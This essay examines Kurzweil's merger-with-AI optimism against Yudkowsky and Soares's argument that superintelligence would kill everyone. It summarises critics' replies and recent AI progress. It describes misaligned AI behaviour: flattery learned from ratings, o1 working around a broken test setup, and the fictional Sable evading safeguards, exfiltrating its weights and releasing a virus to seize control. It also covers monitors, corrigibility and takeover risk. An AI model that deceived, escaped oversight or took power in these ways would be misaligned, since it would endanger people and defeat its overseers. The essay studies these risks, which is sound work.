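People who survive by merging with AI may also not stay good. In 2005 Kurzweil argued that AI "will reflect our values because it will be us", and he repeats the idea in 2024. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, asked "But which of us?" in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005). He expected the wealthy and powerful to get the technology first, and everyone else to get it later only if those people allowed it. He also expected enhanced humans to keep their competitive instincts, and thought the gap in intelligence between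 them and ordinary people could become greater than the gap between people and their pets. Hibbard added that Kurzweil's argument could also be made about nuclear weapons, which "we" also build and control.

Kurzweil answers the worry about unequal access by pointing to falling prices. In 2005 he expected the lag between rich and poor buyers to shrink from ten years to two or three by the mid-2020s. But if the first buyers' minds doubled in capacity every six months, even that lag would let their capacity grow 16 to 64 times before poorer buyers could begin.

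### What would the human part decide?

Kurzweil notes that governments want humans to keep control of nuclear weapons, and he asks where human decision-making will be once people's own thoughts rely mostly on nonbiological systems. He doesn't answer directly, but concludes that people should stop relying on "the unstable distinction between humans and AI" and work on making AI systems safe and aligned with human wellbeing. He in effect concedes that merging with AI would not replace the work of aligning it.

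The biological part of a merged mind might stay in charge despite being small. In the example above, it makes up about 1.2 percent of the mind by 2045. The hypothalamus is a much smaller fraction of the brain, but it makes people hungry and thirsty, and the rest of the brain works out how to get food and water. A biological brain could direct a large electronic one in the same way.

But the parts of the brain evolved together in one body, which lived or died as a whole. A company would build, train and update the electronic part, and run it on its own computers. Someone with such an extension might be deciding whether to sign a contract and suddenly feel sure that signing is right. That feeling is useful if the extension's goals match its owner's. But if training has given it some other goal, the owner may not be able to tell, because the conclusion would feel like their own. People can at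 least distrust what a chatbot tells them. Merging therefore makes a misaligned AI more dangerous, although it also makes an aligned one more useful.

A well-meaning system could also make mistakes that a brain would not. The Conversation's *Merging our brains with machines won't stop the rise of the robots* notes that changing less than 1 percent of a picture of a person can make an image-recognition system label it a bicycle. In an example Kean recounts, Kurzweil himself calls the cognition of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, "quite alien to our own". One clue asked for a body with 736 members elected every five years. Watson correctly answered the European Parliament, but its third choice was "universal suffrage".

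Kean asks how people could connect their brains to something like this without getting an incoherent jumble. Engineers might solve that problem with software that translates between the brain and the AI, much as today's decoders learn a particular patient's signals. The person would then receive thoughts in a familiar form, but an alien process would still produce them. This fits badly with Kurzweil's description of AI as an extension of ourselves.

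### The AI comes first

The biggest problem with relying on a merger for safety is its timing. Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029, and he told Science Friday that a machine would probably pass the Turing test sooner, but he doesn't expect people to connect their brains to the cloud until the 2030s. On his schedule, AI that matches or surpasses people will exist for several years before anyone can merge with it, and for almost a decade before most human thinking is nonbiological.

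Superhuman AI has to come before the merger, because Kurzweil expects engineers to build the advanced interfaces "aided by superhuman AI". People would be asking that AI to help design machines that enter their brains, which would be extremely dangerous unless they had already solved the alignment problem without merging. He also expects progress to become much faster once computers design better AI on their own, and looks forward to "cutting humans out of the loop of AI development". The merger is supposed to keep humans involved in superintelligence, but on his account humans will already have stepped aside while AI systems develop the technology for it.

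Yudkowsky doubts that merging will produce the first superhuman minds. He told Horgan that nobody could even begin to fit a horse with a robotic exoskeleton until a century after the first cars, "and a real car would still be faster than that". Improving an evolved body is harder than building a machine from scratch, because engineers have to work around muscles and nerves that nobody designed for the purpose. Yudkowsky also said he didn't want to be a cyborg when asked about his own chances of becoming a superintelligent one.

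Kurzweil writes that neurons work at several hundred cycles per second and digital circuits at several billion, which is about ten million times faster. This difference suggests that a merged mind would lose to an AI if its electronic part had to wait for its biological part to approve each decision. If the electronic part didn't wait, the biological part would no longer decide much. A person could still set general goals and leave the details to the machine, as a chief executive does with employees. That would work if the machine faithfully pursued those goals, so it too depends on alignment.

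### Kurzweil's other safeguards

Until the merger, people would therefore need some other protection. Kurzweil's chapter "Peril" covers nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and self-replicating nanobots as well as AI. He separates deliberate misuse of AI from two kinds of accident: developers may give a system a goal that fails to capture what they want, or the system may learn something different from the goal they gave it. He worries especially about misuse because the same technology can help and harm. A drone that delivers medicine to a hospital cut off by rain could later carry a bomb there, and an AI that can stop a nuclear attack might also be able to launch one.

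Kurzweil's first safeguard is alignment research. In 2017 he attended a conference at Asilomar that produced a list of principles for AI, modeled on the biologists' guidelines of 1975. One principle is that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. He also hopes for progress on "eliciting latent knowledge", an effort to make an AI report all the relevant information it has instead of what it predicts people want to hear. In the book he also includes proposals to have AIs point out flaws in each other's arguments while a human judges, and to use weaker AIs to help people align stronger ones.

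Kurzweil concedes that people "simply won't have the capacity" to fully understand most decisions of a superintelligent AI, whatever explanations it gives. If a program played the board game Go far better than any human, even the world's best player would not entirely grasp its explanation of a move. This doesn't matter much in Go, where anyone can see who won. But if a superintelligence recommended a new economic policy or a change to the human genome, people might not find out for years whether it had served their interests.

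Kurzweil was even less hopeful in 2005, when he ruled out any purely technical strategy because a greater intelligence will always get around the measures of a lesser one. Hibbard (2006), in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, objected that this isn't true if the greater intelligence doesn't want to get around them. If it shares people's aims, their safety doesn't depend on restraining it. Hibbard thought Yudkowsky's institute agreed with him on this point, though not on the details.

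Hibbard's objection is logically sound, and Kurzweil's 2024 support for alignment research suggests that he now accepts something like it. It also makes people's safety depend entirely on getting the AI's motives right, because its designers won't be able to overrule it afterwards. In 2005, Kurzweil instead proposed defending against a pathological AI with "a yet more intelligent AI". When his imagined questioner asked what would happen if that AI was unfriendly too, he replied that the more intelligent civilization has historically prevailed, a pattern that would favor a superintelligence over people.

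Kurzweil's second safeguard is the market. He argues that each step towards superintelligence has to win "market acceptance", so companies have strong incentives to make AI that solves real human problems. Customers reject products that visibly fail them, and companies have spent a lot of money making chatbots more helpful and less offensive as a result. But customers can't reject a defect they can't see, so a system that behaves well until it is powerful would still sell. Buyers may also accept something they don't want. Phoenix predicted that people will hold out against brain chips for a while and then give in because the advantages "will be hard to compete with". That would count as market acceptance whether or not the chips were safe.

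Kurzweil also wants AI's powers to be "broadly distributed", so that their effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole. This would make it harder for one government or company to dominate everyone else, but it would also put dangerous abilities into more hands. Hibbard notes that Kurzweil himself opposed sharing a potential blueprint for a weapon in October 2005, when he and Bill Joy argued against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

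Kurzweil considers it most important to improve "our human governance and social institutions". He is encouraged by the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries pledged to prioritize safe AI development, and by the European Union's AI Act. He also recalls that most people around him in childhood thought nuclear war was almost inevitable, yet it never came. That is a good reason not to give up on politics, but the comparison with AI is imperfect because nuclear weapons have no goals of their own and don't help design their successors.

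Kurzweil acknowledges the limits of his own proposal. Superintelligence could decide a war, so he expects military powers to race for it and perhaps neglect alignment. He also thinks it would be very difficult to restrict any fundamental AI ability. The attempt to ban autonomous weapons supports his pessimism. By 2024, every major military power except China had declined to endorse the campaign for a ban, and China supported banning only the use of such weapons.

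### Does Kurzweil answer Yudkowsky?

An online reviewer who liked *The Singularity Is Nearer* complained that "Peril" mentions misaligned AI without addressing the arguments of those who consider it a grave danger, such as Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The complaint is largely fair, though Kurzweil does mention Yudkowsky elsewhere, when discussing how quickly AI might improve itself. Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion within minutes to months, Hanson expects a gradual change over years, and Kurzweil puts himself somewhere between them. He thinks hardware and real-world data will limit the speed, but he recommends precautions in case they don't.

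This answer addresses speed. The essay adapted from Kurzweil's book doesn't name Yudkowsky, and neither Kurzweil's remarks on takeoff nor his list of safeguards explains why a superintelligence trained by present methods would end up with human values. Kurzweil has some excuse, since Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out more than a year after his. But he had known Yudkowsky for almost two decades, and the argument was far from new in 2024.

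### Yudkowsky and Soares's smaller enhancement

Yudkowsky and Soares also want to make people smarter, but for a different purpose and on a much smaller scale. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of their book's online supplement, they suggest enhancing researchers "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. These researchers would need to be smart enough to work out how to design a safe superintelligence instead of growing one, which would not require minds millions of times larger.

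The supplement compares today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they knew how to turn lead into gold. People usually learn they are wrong by failing, but the first serious failure with superintelligence could leave no chance to try again. The supplement cites Einstein as someone who needed fewer corrections, since he worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before engineers could see clocks on satellites drift as it predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that somewhat smarter people would notice when they were fooling themselves, and would expect an idea to work only when it would.

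They prefer enhanced people to AI researchers because humans come "pre-aligned". A slightly smarter person would have much the same brain and emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI that sounds human might not. Most of the methods listed in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a collection of resources on the same site, are genetic, such as choosing among embryos or editing their DNA. Brain–computer interfaces appear only in a link described as speculation. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the blogger tsvibt (2025) adds that people would have less reason to risk building superhuman AI if millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and aging.

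Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody knows whether their plan to enhance human intelligence would work. Many genes affect intelligence, each only slightly, and a brilliant researcher can still be wrong or selfish. Hibbard's question of *which* people would benefit also applies to their plan. They recognize the danger of a power grab, and recommend choosing people who are already visibly altruistic, enhancing them slowly, and having them work in a well-designed institution. They therefore rely on institutions, much as Kurzweil does.

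Yudkowsky and Soares's plan avoids the problem with Kurzweil's order of events because it puts human enhancement before superintelligence. But it would take a long time. Children born in 2028 from selected embryos would turn 25 in 2053, eight years after Kurzweil expects the singularity. Editing adults' brains might be quicker, if it is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhanced researchers would probably need years or decades and could not win a race against the AI companies, so they think their plan can work only if governments stop that race first.

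## Why do Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone?

Yudkowsky and Soares want some people to become smarter before anyone builds a superintelligence, because they think one built with present methods would kill everybody. Most of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is an argument for this conclusion. Together with the book's online supplement, it comes to seven premises:

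1. Intelligence is the ability to predict the world and to steer it, and machines can become much better at both than people are.
2. Developers grow modern AI by training it, so they can neither write in its goals nor read them off afterwards.
3. Training an AI to succeed at hard tasks gives it something like wants.
4. Those wants will probably not match what the developers were training for.
5. Keeping people alive is not the best way to achieve most of the goals an AI could end up with.
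6. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
7. Developers therefore have to get alignment right the first time an AI is powerful enough to win, and nobody knows how to do that.

The argument does not require the AI to be conscious or to hate anyone.

### Prediction and steering

Developers can grade predictions objectively, though they have to choose the right score. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 70 percent chance of rain. If its reward equals the probability it gave to what happened, it does best by reporting 100 percent. That gives an average reward of 0.7, while honestly reporting 70 percent gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. MIRI's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* explains that developers avoid this by using the logarithm of the probability. The average reward is then 0.7 log *q* + 0.3 log(1 − *q*), where *q* is the reported chance of rain, and it is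 highest when *q* is 0.7. AIs trained this way tend to converge on the same answers as they improve, because they are all predicting the same world.

Steering means choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome, and there is no single right outcome to steer toward. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled. MIRI argues that more capable minds converge on accurate predictions but not on where to steer. It cites a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which roughly states that anyone choosing among uncertain outcomes either wastes opportunities or acts as if guided by probabilities and a utility function. The theorem puts no limit on which outcomes the utility function favors.

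Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. It argues that an economist can understand markets without directing them, and that Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without clearing it. MIRI replies that very good prediction requires some steering. A physicist, for example, may have to design an experiment, discover halfway through that the magnets are too weak, and change the plan. Reason answers that a weather model able to run experiments would be more accurate but still couldn't control the weather.

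Reason is right that skill at prediction doesn't by itself give a machine purposes. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't need the definition of intelligence, as long as companies build machines that steer. Companies are doing so because customers will pay more for an AI that completes a project than for one that only answers questions. Developers now train the models themselves to plan and carry out long tasks, so Reason's claim that engineers build the planning parts of AI agents by hand, using methods that people can interpret, is out of date.

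The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* makes a better objection, which is that Yudkowsky and Soares barely argue for their assumption that nobody can soon build a much better version of ChatGPT, brilliant at answering questions but without long-term goals. The reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with them comes from people who imagine this kind of AI. Even if such a system can be built soon, it would protect people only if every leading company was content to build only harmless advisers. The reviewer notes that some companies are deliberately aiming for a general superintelligence, even though they think it could kill everyone.

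### From training to wants

MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 3* explains that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. The chess program Stockfish protects its queen and sets traps, so in this sense it wants to win, even if it has no feelings. Kraus quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's general rule that a mind "being trained to succeed" is also "being trained to want".

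For example, suppose developers train an AI on thousands of programming jobs and strengthen whatever it did when it succeeded. In one job a server is down, and in another a file is missing. A trick for restarting that server helps only in that one job, but a tendency to notice obstacles and find ways around them helps in almost every job, so training strengthens that tendency.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, extends this argument in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, his reply to a philosophy blogger who estimates the risk at 2.6 percent. Harms expects training to produce a general desire for safety, knowledge and power, because an AI that loses computing power or time is less likely to finish its task. The developers can't check for this desire by reading the AI's hundreds of billions of weights.

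In *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion depends on the way companies grow AI. She points out that in 2006 Yudkowsky already expected superintelligence to have alien values, though he assumed then that programmers would write it by hand. He thought its values would change as it rapidly rewrote itself. Collier also suspects that growing AI might make it safer, since today's systems learn from human writing, which is full of human values. When these systems have misbehaved, their motives have been familiar. Even Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a strange AI, a Microsoft chatbot called "Sydney", behaved like a jealous ex-girlfriend when it tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier adds that such open hostility has since become extremely rare.

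Yudkowsky may have had one good reason in 2006 and another in 2025. But Collier's point about human writing counts against the word "alien", because a model that has learned to imitate people starts out much closer to them than a mind picked at random. That doesn't mean the model will stay close. Collier agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that methods that worked on a fairly small model in 2023 may not work on much more capable ones.

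### Squirrels and sugar

Yudkowsky and Soares's best-known reason for expecting AI to want the wrong things is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favored animals that left more descendants, but it did not give them a wish to leave descendants. A squirrel hides nuts because it has an urge to. According to MIRI's *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, squirrels' ancestors had to survive the winter long before they could understand what winter was, so selection favored a simple urge that happened to work. It doesn't work very well, since a few studies suggest that squirrels leave more than 70 percent of the nuts they hide unrecovered.

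Human taste developed in a similar way. Sweet foods were usually nutritious in the environment where people evolved, so those who enjoyed sugar ate better and had more children. A liking for sugar was also much easier to evolve than a brain that understood nutrition and took pleasure in it. People still like sugar, but sweetness stopped being a reliable sign of nutrition once they became clever enough to invent ice cream. Now anyone who ate only the tastiest foods available would be less healthy and less likely to have children.

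MIRI thinks gradient descent has the same weakness, because it strengthens whatever most easily improves an AI's score. Suppose human raters approve a thousand answers that are both helpful and pleasing to the user. An AI that wants to help and one that wants approval could both get these ratings. Chatbots seem to have acquired something like an urge to flatter, which has harmed users who were losing touch with reality. The supplement also describes a hypothetical AI that learns to paint a barn red. It might come to like bright colors, smooth arm movements or approving looks, all of which lead to red barns during training. A superintelligence could satisfy any of these desires without barns or people.

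Kraus objects that no engineer was supervising evolution, whereas AI developers can pause training, invent tests and make changes. Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger Harms replied to, similarly thinks AI training is more like selective breeding, in which breeders watch what they are getting and choose accordingly. He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that methods roughly like today's will avoid catastrophic misalignment.

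Harms agrees that having an intelligent designer is an important difference from evolution and a reason for some hope. But the designer has to anticipate situations that don't exist yet, much as evolution would have had to prepare people for contraception. He imagines a computer copy of a human mind editing itself until it wants only to work as an accountant. Almost none of a language model's training covers how to treat such a being, and a superintelligence would encounter many equally new things. Harms also thinks that training an AI on people's approval teaches it their moral mistakes. If slaveholders had rated an AI's answers, it would have learned to argue for slavery.

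A reader of Harms's post replied that an AI only has to act well in its role and avoid irreversible mistakes, not solve ethics. Harms also conceded that much of his criticism might fail, because he had aimed it at one older training method when the blogger probably meant current methods in general.

The analogy with evolution shows that a process which selects strongly for one thing can produce minds that want something else. Evolution is also the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence from scratch. But it is a single case, and it didn't fail completely even by the standard of reproduction, since there are more than eight billion people and most still want children. The analogy therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that developers won't get exactly the goals they train for than to the claim that the goals AIs end up with will leave no room for people.

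### Why a superintelligence might not keep people alive

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI with strange purposes would be as unlikely to make sure that people flourish as people are to make sure that their houses contain a prime number of stones, because nothing it wanted would require it. Machines of its own design could do any job better than people could. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 5* says that humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem". People could then die as a side effect of what the AI does. The Argument mentions an AI that uses up the oxygen in the atmosphere or runs industries that produce too much heat.

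Soares gives another reason in *But why would the AI kill us?*. People who have just built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be a real threat to the first. So an AI would have a motive to disable humanity even if it had plenty of raw materials. Soares responds to the objection that people haven't killed all the cows by saying that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the automobile.

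A very powerful AI would need to care about people only slightly to leave them a planet. Yudkowsky agrees, but thinks slight concern is as hard to produce as complete concern. In the transcript of a question session for the podcast *Bankless*, he compares it to a computer that runs Windows 11 for only a tiny fraction of the time, which still requires somebody to write all of Windows 11.

The comparison is apt if developers have no idea how to make an AI care about people. But they are already training AI to be considerate, and they could partly succeed. An AI with a distorted version of human kindness might keep people alive, or it might prefer something that only resembles them. If it liked grateful messages, for example, it could build machines to send it billions of them. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that partial success would be a terrible thing to rely on, but they can't show that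 it would always end in extinction.

An AI might also have modest goals that it could achieve without taking over the world, just as a person can get a cup of coffee without doing so. Harms works on *corrigibility*, which means letting people correct or stop an AI, and hopes it may be possible to build AIs whose goals don't give them enough reason to fight for power. He warns that nobody has a reliable method yet, and that companies want their agents to be as effective as possible. This commercial pressure makes ambitious AI likely, but a proof that every capable AI must be ambitious would be a stronger reason to expect extinction.

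### Sable and the question of who would win

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. They expect such an AI to invent weapons that people don't know are possible. It could also copy itself within minutes and think thousands of times faster than a human.

The Argument's reviewer, a parent, finds an analogy from family life more convincing. Young children will lie to one parent about what the other said, not realizing that their parents can text each other. They don't know enough about the world to see what will give them away. People trying to trick or imprison a superintelligence would be in much the same position.

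Yudkowsky and Soares devote three chapters to a fictional AI called Sable, which its makers release with hardly any safety testing. Sable gets around its safeguards, steals its own weights and runs a secret copy of itself. It gains access to biological laboratories and releases a virus that spreads easily and seems mild, but causes hundreds of rare cancers. People turn to AI for cures, which gives Sable more power. It improves itself until it is superintelligent, builds microscopic factories that can copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and sends probes into space. Yudkowsky and Soares want to show that an AI that starts on a company's computers could take control of the physical world, and that something smarter than they are would have many more ways to do it. They don't predict these particular events.

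Kraus thinks the story also shows how many chances people would have to stop such an AI. Sable's makers could take it more seriously when the AI starts thinking in a language they can't interpret. Companies could protect their models' weights better, biological laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI monitors could read everything an AI writes. Kraus finds the public's ignorance especially implausible. Intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects AI of causing the plague, even though Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis. He considers this unrealistic even in 2025, and more so once AI has reached Sable's level.

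By the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of other capable AIs to help people resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to steer those AIs either, and that they might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. This reply is reasonable if alignment is as hard as they think, but anyone who thinks developers can align weaker AIs has less reason to expect humanity's defeat.

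Reason instead objects that societies and ecosystems are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no forecaster, however intelligent, can find out what they will do much faster than by letting them run. That would prevent an AI from controlling every detail of the future, but winning a conflict doesn't require perfect foresight. Better weapons and organization allowed European armies to conquer societies whose economies they could not have predicted.

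Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is a one in five chance that even a superintelligence couldn't defeat humanity. Harms thinks he underestimates what software can do once it has money, human allies and access to laboratories. If exotic weapons are impossible, an AI could use robots with guns. It could also outcompete people economically, or persuade them to hand over control.

Yudkowsky and Soares are most convincing on this premise, as long as the AI exceeds all of humanity at nearly every mental task. They are less convincing about Sable early on, when it is only somewhat superhuman. Kraus doubts that such an AI could easily invent self-replicating factories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to learn as much as possible from existing data and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories, but they can't know how many experiments it would need.

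### One chance to get it right

Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". They compare alignment with three kinds of engineering. Faults in a space probe often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reaction can get out of control faster than its operators can respond. In computer security, an intelligent attacker searches for the one case that the defenders forgot. Anyone who builds a superintelligence would face all three problems at once, and the attacker could be the AI itself.

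Collier thinks this part of the argument is missing a premise, because failure on the first try is close to certain only if researchers can learn almost nothing about a superintelligence from earlier AIs. That would make sense if AI suddenly jumped from below human level to far above it. Yudkowsky has argued for such a jump elsewhere, but Collier found only two sentences about it in the book's introduction. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but it has spent years between the two.

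Yudkowsky responded that his argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, another of Harms's replies, Collier conceded that she had overstated the necessary jump. She still thinks the argument requires a radical break between the first human-level AI and the systems before it.

Kraus likewise doesn't see why there should be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones strong enough to take over. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI that can't kill its testers works "under a different regime" from one that can. Similarly, testing a spacecraft only on Earth doesn't prove that it will survive near Mars.

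Yudkowsky is right that even slow progress must include a first AI capable of taking over, but the speed of progress affects how much researchers know by then. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, safety methods that worked on one will probably work on the next. But an AI's opportunities could still change suddenly. A bank clerk who has never stolen anything may be honest, or may never have had the chance. Similarly, an AI that behaved well only because rebellion was hopeless might act differently once it could win, even if it was barely more capable than its predecessor. Gradual progress makes success on the first critical try much more likely, but far from guaranteed.

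Kraus's main reason for optimism is that researchers could use AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI could help people understand what happens inside a model, but warn that people can spot a problem without knowing how to fix it. They think an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Harms compares this to a mathematical proof, where someone who has checked only 90 percent of the steps can't assume that the theorem is probably true.

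This is a serious problem, but it is a strong claim that every AI that could be useful would be "too dangerous to trust." A weaker AI might suggest experiments people can run themselves, or find a flaw they can confirm. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out a period in which AI is capable enough to contribute useful ideas and safe enough to use. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons not to count on such a period, but they don't prove that it can't happen.

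A smaller disaster might also frighten people into stopping in time. MIRI's *Will there be warning shots?* doesn't rule this out, but argues that a warning helps only people who know what to do with it. After fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the likely causes, and six of their seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. When a chatbot misbehaves, its developers typically retrain it until the behavior becomes rare, without learning exactly what went wrong. MIRI also expects any early disaster to come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence. Companies could then argue that they need smarter AI to prevent the next one.

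Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful. He gives a 60 percent chance that a frightening failure would lead people to shut AI down if the other safeguards had failed. Harms answers that five things would have to happen: the AI does something frightening, people notice, they unite against it, they win, and they keep the technology banned. If each had an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five would be about one in three.

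### What the probabilities add up to

Kraus concludes that the case for extinction depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what people will do before one exists. Suppose that extinction requires a bad answer to all three and that the answers are independent. If each answer has a 90 percent chance of being bad, the chance of extinction is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, the result is 12.5 percent. For extinction to be 99 percent certain, each answer would need about a 99.7 percent chance of being bad.

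Bentham's Bulldog reaches 2.6 percent in this way, using five things that might prevent a catastrophe:

| What might prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does, if the earlier ones fail | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds a superintelligence | 10% | 90% |
| Roughly the present training methods align it | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| A frightening failure leads to a shutdown | 60% | 3.2% |
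| The AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Yudkowsky has warned against this kind of calculation for years. *Multiple stage fallacy* explains his objection with an example from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance of passing each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Two more stages at 50 percent would have left him with a 25 percent chance, but prediction markets gave him 75 percent. Anyone who had watched Trump pass four stages should have concluded that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed.

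The multiplication is valid if each probability takes full account of the earlier stages, but people rarely adjust their estimates enough. They also tend to choose moderate probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by adding more stages. And they overlook other routes to the same result. Trump, for instance, won enough delegates to skip the contested convention that Silver had listed as the last stage.

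Harms finds all three mistakes in the 2.6 percent estimate. If present training methods failed, that would suggest that alignment is hard, so better methods would also be less likely to work. But Bentham's Bulldog gives both a 70 percent chance of working and lists some of the same techniques under each. Lowering the chance that better methods work to 30 percent and the chance of a shutdown to 20 percent raises the final risk from 2.6 to 12 percent. The calculation also leaves out the risk that people deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe, which Bentham's Bulldog separately puts at 8 percent.

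It is just as easy to exaggerate a risk. Harms notes that someone who guessed a 1 percent chance of disaster in each of the next hundred years would get a 63 percent chance overall. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a similar error, in which someone lists many routes to an event, slightly overestimates the probability of each and adds them up. Yudkowsky and Soares may be making this mistake when they argue that so many paths lead to extinction that the details hardly matter.

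Yudkowsky's warning is a good reason to distrust the 2.6 percent figure, but it doesn't justify believing that death is nearly certain. According to Kraus, he once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of dying because of AI, although he generally objects to giving such numbers. Harms says that this pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none. Harms also thinks that a non-expert who finishes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares is mistaken, because nobody should become so sure of a controversial claim from one book. One reader replied that many other researchers have also failed to find a solution but aren't 99 percent sure of extinction, and wanted the book to explain what Yudkowsky knows that those researchers don't.

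Yudkowsky and Soares make a strong case that the risk is serious. Developers don't know how to choose an AI's goals precisely, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals could probably defeat humanity. But near-certainty that everyone would die also requires that partial success at alignment won't be enough, that weaker AIs can't help, and that no warning will stop the companies in time. Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to worry about each of these but don't establish any.

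Even the 2.6 percent estimate implies an expected 216 million deaths in a world of 8.3 billion people, and Harms praises Bentham's Bulldog for recognizing how outrageous such a risk is. Whether the true figure is closer to 2.6 or 99 percent matters most for choosing a remedy. Better alignment research and monitoring might remove most of the remaining danger if the risk is near 2.6 percent, but almost nothing except not building superintelligent AI would help if it is near 99 percent.

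## What do the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show about the two accounts?

GPT-4 and Gemini were the leading models when Kurzweil finished *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out little more than a year later. Since then, AI systems have taken over a real share of AI research, and researchers have found better ways to test what goals training gives a model. These results bear on both accounts, though none comes from a superintelligence.

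### Two readings of the same models

Kurzweil thinks language models show that neural networks were a good idea all along and only needed cheaper hardware. He sees it as a key advantage of neural networks that people can use them to solve problems "without understanding them". He also thinks people keep underrating the results. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, said that describing an image would be one of the hardest things for a machine to do, and thought it was at least two decades away. The following month, Google presented an AI that could do it. Poggio then questioned whether this was real intelligence.

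Kurzweil adds that a neural network can become more than 90 percent accurate even if only 60 percent of its training labels are correct, because random mistakes cancel out. For example, if 101 people say whether a picture shows a dog, and each is independently right 60 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But this works only if people make different mistakes. If all 101 prefer flattering answers to honest ones, a model trained on their ratings will learn to flatter, and it will get better at flattery with more ratings.

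Yudkowsky and Soares see language models as alien minds that seem friendly on the surface. Johnson's *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* (2026) summarizes their expectation that AI will have an "alien set of preferences and values". They think a model can predict what a kind person would write without being kind, much as a sober actor can play a drunk.

Yudkowsky and Soares use OpenAI's o1 as an example. In a 2024 security test, o1 had to break into a server and retrieve a secret file, but the testers had failed to start the server. The model found another weakness in the test system, started the server itself and had it print the file. The blogger cipher, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*, notes that the testers had prompted o1 to hack a computer system. The test therefore shows that o1 got around an obstacle that made the task impossible as set up,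 not that it rebelled against its testers.

Talking to a model can't show whether its friendliness is superficial, because a kind model and one pretending to be kind would give the same answers. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's case as unfalsifiable. If friendly and hostile behavior both count as evidence for a theory, neither is strong evidence. Some of the recent experiments avoid this problem, because their results could have counted against Yudkowsky and Soares's case.

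### "Foom" in Kurzweil and Yudkowsky

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both expect AI to speed up AI research. Kurzweil reasons that computers work much faster than people, so leaving people out of AI development would bring "stunning rates of progress". In a passage that The New Republic quotes, he says theorists jokingly call this "foom", like a comic-book sound effect for progress shooting off the end of a graph. Of the abilities AI still lacks, he considers developing its own software the most important for the singularity. He expects self-improving AI in the 2030s.

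Yudkowsky expects a more abrupt change, which LessWrong calls a *hard takeoff*. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in minutes, days or months, whereas a *soft takeoff* takes years or decades. Yudkowsky gives two reasons for his view. One is that there may be an *overhang*, a large stock of resources, such as computers, that existing AI uses badly and a slightly better program could exploit at once. The other is that humans differ little from chimpanzees genetically but are far more capable, which suggests that a small improvement in a mind's design can have enormous effects.

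A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* objected that he seemed to expect an AI to "just sit down in the cellar and think". The commenter thought he underestimated how much knowledge comes from experience. If that is right, an AI has to run experiments to improve itself, and those take time and hardware.

### How much AI research AI does now

AI now does most of the programming at the leading companies. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that most people he meets at these companies code entirely through AI systems. He concludes that AI has automated a major component of AI research. Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code (The Decoder).

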